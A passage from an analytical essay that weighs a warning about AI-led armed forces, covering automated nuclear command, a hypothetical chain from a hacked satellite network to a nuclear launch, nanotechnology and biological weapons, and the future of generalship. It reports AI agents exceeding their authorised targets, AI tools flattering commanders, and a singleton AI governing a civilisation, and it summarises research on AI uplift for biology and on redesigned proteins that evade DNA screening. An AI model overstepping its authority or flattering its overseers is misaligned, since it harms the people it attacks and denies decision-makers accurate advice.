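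The pressure would be greatest if AI also made nuclear weapons easier to find. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and believes that ten must survive a first strike for its threat of retaliation to work. If the enemy can find and destroy 80 per cent of them, 20 survive and the threat still works. If AI analysis of satellite images raises that to 95 per cent, only five survive, and the country has a reason to fire its missiles at the first warning.

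Horowitz and colleagues caution that an attacker would have to track nearly all of its enemy's launchers until its own weapons arrived, not just find them. But a country may fear for its ability to retaliate if it merely believes its enemy can do this. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries with that fear to accept the riskiest forms of automation. A ruler who fears a coup might also automate his nuclear forces to keep control of them among a few people he trusts.

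In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to use machine learning in nuclear operations, because experts knew that it was easy to fool and sometimes behaved in ways its designers had not intended. Those weaknesses are still a good reason for caution, although the models have improved greatly since then.

### What governments have promised

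On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement the United States and China had made together. The statement is not a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to check what the other does.

In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mexico had proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The votes against included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, but not China, the United Nations recorded. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026,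 according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

American policy is closer to the resolution than that vote suggests. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made the same commitment that year. In December 2024 Congress said in a defence law that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires deliberate human action. None of this prevents the United States from using AI in its warning systems.

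Russia had made no comparable public promise by the time of the vote. Under its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, the president decides on nuclear use. The commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo that would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. Horowitz and colleagues had warned that uncrewed nuclear weapons could go out of control or be taken over by hackers.

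China made the joint statement with Biden and has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first. According to the Pentagon, it is also building the ability to launch a counterattack on warning, before enemy missiles land. Such a launch would be compatible with China's promise only if the warning were correct, so a false alarm would become much more dangerous.

More governments made similar appeals in late 2026. India told a UN committee in October that people should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear powers to ensure human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries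 attended their conference.

### A chain from a hacked network to a nuclear launch

Riley warns about AI combining these three domains, as it might in the following imagined crisis. State A and State B are close to war. A's headquarters tells its AI agents to map B's military communications. The agents go beyond their authorised targets and enter a network that controls satellites. The network crashes, and B loses contact with several satellites, including one used to detect missiles.

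B's warning software now has less data than usual, and its designers have programmed it to treat an attack on satellites as a frequent first step in a nuclear war. An hour later, A launches a research rocket that it had announced weeks before. The software classifies the rocket as a missile, and B's leader hears that he has nine minutes to decide how to respond.

| Link in the chain | Status | Nearest evidence |
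|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack targets outside their authority | Observed, but not in a military force | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| A cyberattack cuts off satellite communications | Observed, with people in charge | The attack on Viasat's network in 2022 |
| The same attack blinds missile warning | Conjectured | No publicly known case |
| Warning software mistakes a harmless event for an attack | Observed in an older system, conjectured for AI | The Soviet false alarm of 1983 |
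| A leader short of time orders a nuclear attack | Simulated | Language models in Payne's nuclear crises |

The last step, from a false warning to a nuclear launch, is the least certain. In January 1995 Russian officers detected a research rocket launched from Norway and feared that it might be an American missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who opened the case that held his launch controls. He waited, and the rocket fell into the sea, but he was not in a crisis at the time and nobody had just blinded his satellites.

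If each of the five links had a 1 in 5 chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 1 in 3,125 chance of happening. If each had a 1 in 2 chance, it would be 1 in 32. Nobody knows the real numbers. The links would also not be independent, because the same crisis could make the agents' orders more aggressive, the software more sensitive and the leader more afraid.

AI never has the authority to launch a nuclear weapon in this story, but it influences the decision twice, by causing the loss of the satellite and by interpreting the rocket. Suppose the leader's screen shows "attack, 95 per cent", and the software has discarded one radar's contrary reading as unreliable. He is free to choose, but most of what he knows about the apparent attack comes from the software. If the screen also showed the contrary reading, the loss of the satellite and the announced rocket launch,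 he might wait, as Yeltsin did.

B would have complied with the principle that Biden and Xi affirmed, because a person decided to use nuclear weapons. The American promise of 2022 is stronger because it also covers critical actions that inform the president. But an officer who had two minutes to check the software's conclusion before passing it on might satisfy that promise too.

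## Do nanotechnology and biotechnology belong in the warning?

In his article for the Centre for Historical Analysis and Conflict Research, Riley imagines AI combining the means of war in space, cyberspace and the nuclear domain with "nano-technologies and bio-technologies", but he explains neither. The case for including biotechnology in his warning is stronger, because states have built biological weapons, which could kill enormous numbers of people. But researchers have mostly measured whether AI helps people make these weapons, which is a different danger from an AI that commands their use. Existing nanotechnology mostly improves ordinary equipment, and nobody has built the kind that might destroy the world.

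Three questions can test whether each technology belongs in the warning: does the capability exist, would an AI-led force gain from it, and would removing people from command make it more dangerous? The third is easy to forget because a weapon can be appalling even if it is no more dangerous under AI command than under human command.

### Nanotechnology in armies

Nanotechnology is the design of structures between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. A human hair is at least 50,000 nanometres wide. Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, found that a quarter to a third of US government spending on nanotechnology went to military research. He listed possible uses including lighter vehicles, tiny sensors, small satellites, guns without metal parts, implants to shorten soldiers' reaction times, and autonomous robots of all sizes. In *Military Nanotechnology*,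 the full version of the study, Altmann (2006) said these might arrive in ten to twenty years.

The twenty years have now passed, and the record is mixed. Small satellites are common and some autonomous weapons exist, but no army is known to give its soldiers brain implants routinely. The technologies that did arrive owe at least as much to better software, cheap electronics and cheaper rockets as to new materials. In 2005 Altmann thought that AI might advance only slowly, as it had before, but it has since advanced faster than most of the technologies on his list.

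The most important military nanotechnology is probably the computer chip. The transistors in Altmann's table of typical sizes measured about 100 nanometres, and the smallest parts of today's transistors are many times smaller. Altmann expected tiny, powerful computers to run increasingly autonomous systems that would manage battles and plan strategy with humanlike reasoning. An AI-led force would need such chips, but Riley already assumes a machine able to command, so listing its chips as a separate danger would count them twice.

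### Robots too small to notice

Altmann worried more about very small robots. Before a war, an army could send them secretly into enemy territory to wait beside radars and headquarters, then attack them or guide missiles to them. The victim would have almost no warning. A government that found one could not easily tell whether it was meant for spying or attack. Altmann expected commanders to become nervous and have their equipment programmed to react fast. This could start a flash war with one side's machines already inside the other's defences.

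His list of possible defences includes processing information faster, making more decisions autonomously and replacing people with machines. If tiny robots worked as he feared, protecting a headquarters from them would be another reason to automate it. This is the best argument for including nanotechnology in Riley's warning, and it passes the second and third tests.

It does much worse on the first. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes robots about 0.3 millimetres long, each with a processor, a temperature sensor and solar cells. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* calls them the first truly autonomous, programmable robots of that size. In one experiment, the team programmed a robot to look for warmth. Without further instructions, it swam in arcs when the water grew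 colder and turned on the spot when it reached warmer water. When the researchers reversed the temperature gradient, it set off again.

These robots cost about a penny each and can work for months, but they would be poorly suited to sabotage. They work only in liquid and need light for power. Their memory holds roughly 500 bits, enough for about 60 letters of text. At their typical speed of three to five micrometres a second, they would take two to four days to swim a metre and more than six years to swim a kilometre. The University Network's *World’s Smallest Programmable Robots Could Transform Medicine* reports that they swim only in carefully prepared laboratory conditions.

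The robots will improve, and Lassiter and colleagues estimate that a more advanced manufacturing process could increase their memory nearly a hundredfold. According to the University of Michigan's *World's smallest programmable robots perform tasks* (2025), US Army and Air Force research offices paid for part of the work, but the scientists propose using the robots to monitor cells and build tiny devices. Military offices fund a lot of basic science, so the money is weak evidence that anyone plans a weapon.

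Ordinary drones have already done much of what Altmann feared. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched more than 100 drones from lorries that its agents had parked near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, and hit bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. People planned the attack and piloted the drones, which were small enough to hide under the roof of a cargo container but did not require nanotechnology. Altmann had recommended banning nearly all mobile systems below a size limit of between 20 and 50 centimetres, which would have covered many of the attack drones now flying over Ukraine.

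### Machines that copy themselves

The more frightening kind of nanotechnology comes from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the American engineer Eric Drexler. He proposed an "assembler", a molecular machine that would follow a program to build almost anything from smaller molecules, including another assembler. In his example, each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become more than 68 billion. In less than two days, the machines would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of material long before then.

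Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" of this sort could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. The scenario became known as "grey goo". Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote his warning in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* but prefer the term "global ecophagy", which roughly means eating the world.

Scientists disagreed about whether such machines were possible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". He argued that an assembler's fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too thick to place single atoms precisely, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler's side replied that ribosomes in living cells are already molecular machines, which build proteins from a coded program. Altmann thought their later exchange clarified little. He knew of no peer-reviewed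 paper that refuted the basic idea, so he treated it as possible in principle. Nobody is known to have built an assembler since.

Drexler himself tried to calm the fear. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Drexler (2004) explains in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that systems without self-replication would be simpler and more efficient. A molecular factory could stand on a bench and depend on people for its power, chemicals and instructions. Even if it made parts for a second factory, it could not escape and live on leaves.

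This is a good reply to the fear of an accident in ordinary industry. It does not rule out a government building a replicator deliberately, since Drexler still thought runaway replicators were theoretically possible. But nobody could control such a machine once it was loose, even if a human general had released it. The scenario therefore fails the first test, and on the third it is a reason never to build the machine rather than to keep people in command.

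Drexler also complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from strategic competition. Gubrud had already argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate, but that self-copying factories would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable. Suppose two rivals can each double their output of weapons in a year. If one starts a month late, it falls about 6 per cent behind. If doubling takes three days, the same delay puts it behind by a factor of about 1,000. Its government would have to respond almost at once, perhaps by bombing the other's factories.

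Gubrud's argument would also apply to larger machines if AI fully automated factories. Robots that built more robots out of steel and ordinary chips could create the same instability if they did it fast enough. The argument depends on the speed of production, and a molecular assembler is only one hypothetical way to achieve it.

### Why armies gave up biological weapons

Biological weapons pass the first test without AI, since several states made them in the twentieth century. Commanders found them very hard to use. Disease takes days to appear, so it can't help a division that has to cross a river the same day. Weather affects where a biological agent spreads, and a contagious one may reach neutral countries or the attacker's home country, carried by returning soldiers.

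In 1942, the Japanese army spread disease in China's Zhejiang province, and some of its own troops then moved through the area. A Japanese prisoner later told American interrogators that more than 10,000 of those troops had fallen ill and about 1,700 had died. The same year, Britain began testing a biological weapon on the Scottish island of Gruinard, which it did not declare safe until 1990. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

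The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited biological warfare. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons designed to deliver them. States may still do defensive research, for example on vaccines. The convention applies whatever an agent's origin, so a government could not avoid the ban by having an AI design one.

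But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, so AI might help to police the ban as well as to break it.

An AI-led force might have more use for biological weapons than a human army, because robots don't fall ill. The danger to one's own troops, one of the main reasons for restraint, would be weaker. But if the enemy's army also consisted of robots, a biological weapon would harm only civilians, and a contagious disease could still reach the attacker's own cities. The attacker could use such a weapon to continue the war by threatening the population of a country whose robots had already lost.

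### Beginners in a laboratory

Researchers have studied AI's role at a much earlier stage, when somebody is trying to learn the laboratory work. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, suggest that AI could let one determined person do what once took a team of experts. They call this misuse, because people choose the harm and the AI may work exactly as designed. They distinguish it from misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that people did not intend. An AI general that released a disease could be a case of either, depending on its government's orders.

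In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that claim. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks measured laboratory skill, and the participants did not make a weapon. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best language models then available, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and nobody taught either group the science.

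The study mainly measured how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The trial does not show that the AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of its members reached the step than in the other group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

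Participants with AI thought it less helpful at the end than near the beginning, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. Watching someone's hands may teach a beginner more than reading instructions, and beginners often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong.

The trial is the best public evidence about beginners, but it tells us less about armies. It used models that are now more than a year old. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which makes the work easier than it would be for a lone criminal, while a state could also employ trained biologists. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, was one of the funders, though it had no authority over the design.)

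Experts may get more out of AI than beginners. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can ask precise questions and judge the answers, and they cite recent demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers. A state with its own biologists might therefore gain more than the trial's participants did, but the trial did not test this.

Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the checking software often missed them. The team worked entirely on computers and warned the suppliers before publishing. Once patched, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Such checks can stop a person, or an AI acting without permission, from buying dangerous material by post, but they would do little to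 stop a government with its own laboratories.

### Who could refuse?

None of this research tests an AI that decides whether to use a biological weapon. An AI commander could use only the weapons it was given, and a state that obeyed the Biological Weapons Convention would have no biological weapons to give it. The most important human decision therefore comes years before the war, when a government chooses whether to start a weapons programme. Keeping human generals in command could not make up for a decision to start one, and nobody proposes to make biological weapons acceptable by having a person approve each attack.

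Removing people could still add to the danger if a government kept a secret stockpile of biological weapons. Making and using them takes scientists, guards, pilots and commanders, any of whom may refuse to take part or reveal the secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, a director in the Soviet programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what his government had been hiding. A more automated programme would have fewer people who could expose it. An AI commander also might not refuse an illegal order unless its makers had built in a refusal that the government could not remove.

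Altmann also saw a risk that new biological weapons would seem easier to control, making governments more tempted to use them. Older biological weapons were unpredictable, which gave even leaders who did not care about the law a reason for restraint. An AI's confident forecast that an outbreak would stay within a border could weaken that restraint, even if the forecast was wrong. A human general would at least have a chance to question the basis for the forecast.

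### Adding one speculation to another

The scenario in Riley's sentence requires AI to control several kinds of weapon and combine them with nanotechnology and biotechnology. Each added requirement can only make the full scenario less likely. Suppose there were independent 1 in 10 chances that AI takes over military command, that somebody builds a self-replicating machine and that an army uses a biological weapon. The chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. A longer list of separate dangers is still more worrying, because it raises the chance of at least one happening, which in this example would be about 27 per cent.

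People often think a detailed story is more likely, because details make it easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others to estimate the chance of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave estimates about three times as high, although its scenario could not be more likely than the first.

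An unlikely danger may still deserve attention if it is terrible enough. Suppose an AI-led war has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and would kill a million people, which makes the expected toll 100,000 deaths. Now suppose such a war would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of also starting an epidemic that killed a billion. The chance of both is only 1 in 10,000, but the epidemic adds another 100,000 expected deaths and doubles the total.

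That calculation supports efforts to prevent epidemics, but it supports human command only if people would make an epidemic less likely. If the same war under human generals also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, keeping the generals would prevent none of the second 100,000 deaths, whereas if they cut the chance to 1 in 2,000, keeping them would prevent half. Nobody has measured either probability, and laboratory trials with beginners cannot provide them.

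The two technologies therefore slightly strengthen the case for human command. Small hidden robots could shorten the time for decisions and push armies towards automation, as ordinary drones already do, and people in a biological weapons programme can refuse orders or expose the programme. Grey goo does not strengthen the case, and any help that AI gives people in making weapons is mainly a reason to control access to AI and dangerous materials. Riley could leave both technologies out and have two fewer assumptions to defend, because an AI with nuclear weapons would be enough to make the results of his war impossible to foresee.

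## Would human generalship come to an end?

Finally, Riley claims that AI-led forces would end generalship as people have understood it. Machines could take over much of a general's planning, and robot soldiers would not need a general to inspire them. But a general also has to answer for what the force does, and no existing machine can do that. Generalship could therefore end without a machine becoming a general, if machines directed the fighting, ministers answered for it, and nobody did both.

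### From in the loop to under it

Ben Zweibelson expects people to lose their place in war gradually over the rest of the century. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, he prefers "behind the loop" to the usual "out of the loop", because people may still be watching a machine that has become too fast for them to follow. He also adds a position "under the loop", where AI makes every important decision for a society and ordinary people live with the results. The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound like whale song to an advanced computer.

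Zweibelson thinks people will keep making most battlefield decisions for another decade or two. He tentatively predicts that they will slide behind the loop between 2040 and 2080, and move under it between 2075 and 2100. He bases these dates on surveys of AI researchers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reported in 2014, so they reflect expert opinion from more than a decade ago. Zweibelson also accepts that the change could be centuries away, and that AI may never match people at every kind of task.

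At the extreme, one AI might make decisions for everybody. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, borrows Bostrom's word "singleton" for a single decision-maker with authority over a whole civilisation. No emperor or government has had that much authority, and he thinks human intelligence is too limited to exercise it. A far more intelligent AI might devise strategy, conduct diplomacy and control nuclear weapons. It might abolish war, or its arrival might start a war between the state that had it and the states still trying to build their own.

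A singleton, meaning one AI that governed everyone, would end generalship, though not in the way Riley feared. Generals and wars between AI-led forces both require an enemy, and a singleton would have none. The danger would instead be tyranny. The war Riley described could happen only earlier, while rival AIs were still competing to become the singleton.

Zweibelson answers sceptics by recalling that in 1903 the New York Times said flying machines might be ten million years away, a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew. This shows that confident sceptics can be very wrong, but Thomas Adams was also wrong when he predicted just as confidently in 2001 that machines would soon outrun human control of battles.

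### One order for a whole war

*Humanity's Last Order*, the Small Wars Journal article that forecasts defeat for human-controlled forces, leaves the general one large job, which is to write the "commander's intent", a statement of what the force is to achieve. Officers today keep such statements short. James Lacey, who wrote the article and teaches at the US Marine Corps War College, expects the general's statement to run to tens of thousands of pages and guide every decision the AI makes until the war ends. After entering it into the system, the general would give the AI no further orders.

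Lacey describes how the machines would then fight. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets lost 1,000 drones attacking one of them, a tactical AI agent would reassign the remaining 9,000. If the whole swarm were lost, a higher agent would send drones from elsewhere. If losses in the Taiwan Strait became very heavy, agents at the operational level might abandon the strait and look for better opportunities in another region. Meanwhile, the system would rewrite its own software, and by the end of the first day it might be ten times better at fighting.

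Abandoning the strait might be a sensible use of drones, but in a war over Taiwan it would mean giving up what the government was fighting for. The general could forbid it in his statement of intent, but he would have to foresee every such choice. Lacey accepts that the AI would have no moral scruples of its own, so officers would also have to write down every restraint they now expect from a decent commander.

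The length of the order is another problem. At two minutes a page, a general would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read 30,000 pages. Lacey also expects the document to keep changing as weapons and enemies change. Teams of officers and AI would draft it, and the general might well sign a final order he had never read in full.

Lacey leaves more to people than his title suggests. He wants humans to keep the decision to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. He would, however, let the machines defend themselves without waiting for a president. He also accepts that the loser might fight on, that both sides might run out of drones and missiles, and that the AI might fail when it met something outside its training. Soldiers would then have to take and hold ground, still with AI's help. So he predicts that AI will replace human commanders in the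 opening battles, and that humans will partly regain command if those battles don't decide the war.

Lacey's evidence is mostly about targeting. He credits AI tools with enabling the United States to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. We cannot tell from that rate whether AI could have judged what the strikes were achieving. Lacey starts from four forecasts of artificial general intelligence, all by heads of companies that build AI, and expects it by 2035 even if he doubles the most pessimistic timeline.

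### A team of eager staff officers

In the CHACR issue that contained Riley's warning, the other contributors expect AI to help generals rather than replace them. Michael Neiberg, of the US Army War College, advises senior leaders to treat AI as "a team of eager staff officers" who work hard, try to please and sometimes make mistakes. When he asked his students for historical parallels to the war in Gaza, they thought first of their own experience of urban fighting in Iraq. An AI tool suggested the Troubles in Northern Ireland, the Allied bombing campaign of the Second World War and the battle for Manila in 1945. Nobody in the class had considered Northern Ireland, and Neiberg found that the discussion became much richer.

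The exercise shows that AI can widen a discussion, but it did not test whether the students made better decisions afterwards. Neiberg also warns that AI models tend to produce flattering answers unless told to be critical.

In the same CHACR issue, the historian Spencer Jones describes how subordinates deferred to Douglas Haig, who commanded the British army on the Western Front from 1916. Haig's chief of intelligence tended to tell him what he wanted to hear, and his chief of staff was too much in awe of him to give independent advice. Before the Battle of the Somme, Haig rejected a methodical plan in favour of a much more ambitious one. Henry Rawlinson, the general who had to carry it out, never believed in it but gave way. Software that told Haig what he wanted to hear would have made this problem worse.

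Anthony King, a British sociologist who studies armed forces, also expects people to stay in charge. For *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), he interviewed more than a hundred people in defence and technology. He found that armed forces mainly use AI to process data for intelligence, planning and targeting, and he rejects the idea that it is about to automate war. He thinks the bigger change is the close partnership armed forces are forming with technology companies.

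In an earlier book, *Command* (2019), King argued that operations have become too complicated for one general to run alone, so generals now share decisions with deputies and staff. But Riley holds that command is indivisible. If King is right, AI could take over the shared decisions one at a time, and it might replace the general without anyone ever deciding that it should.

King's interviews are good evidence about the tools armies have bought, but weaker evidence against Zweibelson's forecast, which is about machines nobody has built.

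### Guessing what is over the hill

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that improving the same technology with more data and computing power cannot remove AI's limits in tactical or strategic command. They say command depends on abduction (reasoning from evidence to a plausible explanation), while machine learning depends on induction (reasoning from past cases to a general pattern), and that one cannot replace the other.

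Suppose an enemy moves bridging equipment up to a river. A staff officer uses deduction if he calculates that a bridge carrying 400 lorries a day can't supply a force that needs 600. He uses induction if he notes that the enemy crossed within two days 18 of the last 20 times it did this. Abduction might start from the odd fact that the enemy has this time parked the equipment in the open, where drones can see it. The enemy may be careless, or it may want the equipment to be seen so as to draw troops away from somewhere else. Wellington described this kind of reasoning as guessing what was on the other side of the hill.

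Once somebody has listed the explanations, statistics can compare them. Suppose the officer first thinks a real crossing is four times as likely as a feint. He also thinks an enemy planning a real crossing would leave its equipment uncovered one time in ten, and an enemy planning a feint eight times in ten. When he sees the equipment uncovered, the odds of a crossing against a feint become 4 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.8, so a feint is now twice as likely. But the calculation compares only the explanations on the list. It leaves out the possibility that the equipment is in the open because its drivers have run out of fuel, unless somebody thinks to add it.

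The dispute over whether a language model can do this is partly about words. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that such models only appear to reason abductively, because they have learned the patterns of explanation in text that people wrote. A model can produce a plausible explanation but does not check it against the world unless engineers connect the model to other systems. Floridi and his co-authors think this exception proves their point. The limitation matters less for an army, because an AI in a headquarters could send a drone to look over the hill.

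*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of problems. Coming up with an explanation was often harder than choosing one. In one set, a model had to choose the explanation that best connected two observations, and the four larger models scored between 88 and 94 per cent. In one set of medical cases, the best score for naming the right diagnosis was 66 per cent.

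Another of their tests was closer to what an intelligence staff does. The models received evidence about a hacking group in four to six batches and had to name the group after each batch. They rarely changed their first answer. Keeping a first answer is a mistake only if the answer is wrong, but an enemy could exploit a commander with this habit by arranging what he saw first.

However, Salimi and colleagues did not test the AI companies' most capable models, and for this task they switched off the models' built-in reasoning or, where they couldn't, set it to the minimum. The result therefore doesn't show how a reasoning model of 2026, which works through a problem at length before answering, would handle the same evidence. Longer reasoning may not help. On problems where the models had all the evidence from the start, those that wrote longer chains of reasoning tended to be less accurate,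 perhaps because they wrote more when a problem was hard. An earlier review by Salimi and other colleagues, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), covered more than 60 papers and concluded that abductive reasoning in language models "remains at an early stage".

Hunter and Bowen's premise was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. Models can often pick a good explanation and sometimes produce one, whatever philosophers call the process. When Claude Mythos Preview took over an unfamiliar simulated network in 32 steps, it presumably had to form guesses about the network and test them. It is still doubtful that an AI can do this reliably, and especially that it will notice its first explanation has failed when an enemy is working to hide the failure. That is a serious fault in a commander, but better models might reduce it, a possibility Hunter and Bowen denied.

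Another of their objections, which they call the biggest hurdle, is undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. They cite a 2019 proof that no program can work out who will win from every possible position in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, and war is surely no simpler than a card game. But people can't solve undecidable problems either, and they still play *Magic* well. A general has to make better decisions than his enemy, which doesn't require a perfect method.

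### What data cannot settle

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay bases his doubts on the conditions AI needs. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Today's AI mainly supplies the prediction. It can forecast rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also takes judgement about how much one minds getting wet. Businesses have done well with AI where they had plenty of data and agreed on what they wanted. Those conditions are harder to meet in war, because enemies hide and change their behaviour, and governments, allies and generals disagree about the aim.

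Lindsay's main precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an advisory panel on its software because nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Parnas noted that military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Helicopters carried programmers out to navy ships, and computer trucks that had been in Vietnam still had programmers' notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs, and the opening battles Lacey describes might not either. Lacey expects the AI to improve itself as it fights, but it would be learning from an enemy who was trying to mislead it.

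A shortage of data is a bigger problem for an AI general than for a drone, but it doesn't rule out AI generals, because human generals have the same problem. An army that makes 5,000 drone attacks a day will collect 1.8 million examples in a year. If it launches three major offensives a year, it will need ten years of war to collect 30 examples, by which time the weapons and the politics will have changed. Few human generals command in more than one major war, and Napoleon and Wellington both learned much of how to command by reading about earlier campaigns. A language model can read far more history than either of them did, though that doesn't prove it would command well.

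Judgement is harder to replace. Suppose an AI correctly forecasts that one plan has a 70 per cent chance of taking a city, with 4,000 casualties on its own side, and that another has a 40 per cent chance, with 1,000. The first plan adds 30 percentage points for 3,000 more casualties, so it is better only if taking the city is worth more than 10,000 casualties. The AI can calculate that threshold, but no amount of data can settle whether the city is worth that much to the country, because the cabinet may not have decided and may change its mind after a setback.

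Lindsay concludes that an army with more AI will depend more on people, because somebody has to supply the data, repair the systems and decide what to predict. This is a good reason to think wars will still need people, but those people might be programmers, data managers and ministers rather than generals.

### The general's functions, one at a time

AI could perform some of a general's functions. Others would no longer be needed if the general had no human troops, and at least one can't be transferred to a machine.

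| Function | Could AI perform it? | If the troops were machines |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Much of it, once somebody has set the aim | Still needed |
| Judgement under deception | In part, but nobody has shown that it is reliable | Still needed, with deceptions designed for software |
| Leadership | Perhaps in part, by winning | Mostly lapses |
| Political advice | The estimates, but not the independence | Still needed |
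| Accountability | No | Still needed |

Planning is the easiest part of a general's work to hand over to AI. The US Air Force's experiments suggest that software can already beat a human staff at well-defined tactical problems, and it does not get tired. During the British retreat through France in 1914, the army's chief of staff had a breakdown, and the chiefs of staff of two divisions also collapsed. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from Marine Corps University, recommends using AI as a tool and treating human judgement as indispensable. This is sensible advice about how to use AI, but it isn't evidence of what AI can't do.

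A fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine suggests how a planning tool might begin to take over a commander's work. As a swarm of drones heads for Romanian airbases, a planning AI presents the commander with strike orders, new tasks for the air defences and a draft notification to NATO, none of which she requested. She can still refuse, but to do so sensibly she would need another plan, and an army that relied on such software might no longer have the staff to write one.

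Human generals do not set a very high standard of judgement under deception. Stonewall Jackson's only defeat in his three campaigns, at Kernstown in 1862, came after he believed false intelligence. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian troops massing along the Suez Canal and thought war unlikely, partly because Egypt had done the same for exercises. The analysts were capable of abduction, or inferring the best explanation for what they saw, but they still made a faulty induction from those earlier exercises.

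Machines also have a weakness that human generals don't, because an enemy who obtains a copy of the software can practise against it. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games of Go against one of the strongest programs in the world. He used a trick that a second program had found by playing more than a million games against the first. A good human player would have seen through it. The AI's own side can search for weaknesses in the same way and repair them, but it has to find them before the enemy does.

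Andrew Sharpe, a retired major general and the director of CHACR, bases his case for human generals mainly on leadership. He writes that ordinary people do extraordinary things in war only if extraordinary people inspire them. According to an unsigned article in the same issue, soldiers trust generals who win, don't waste lives and share their soldiers' dangers. A machine might win and save lives, but it could not share a soldier's danger. However, few soldiers in a large modern army see their general do so either, and Riley himself expects operations in space and cyberspace to keep generals in their headquarters.

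None of this applies to robots, which need no courage and will not run away. Sharpe's argument therefore weakens as machines replace soldiers, although some people would remain to pilot and repair the machines. An army of 1,000 people and 20,000 robots would need about as much leadership as a large battalion does now, which a lieutenant-colonel can provide.

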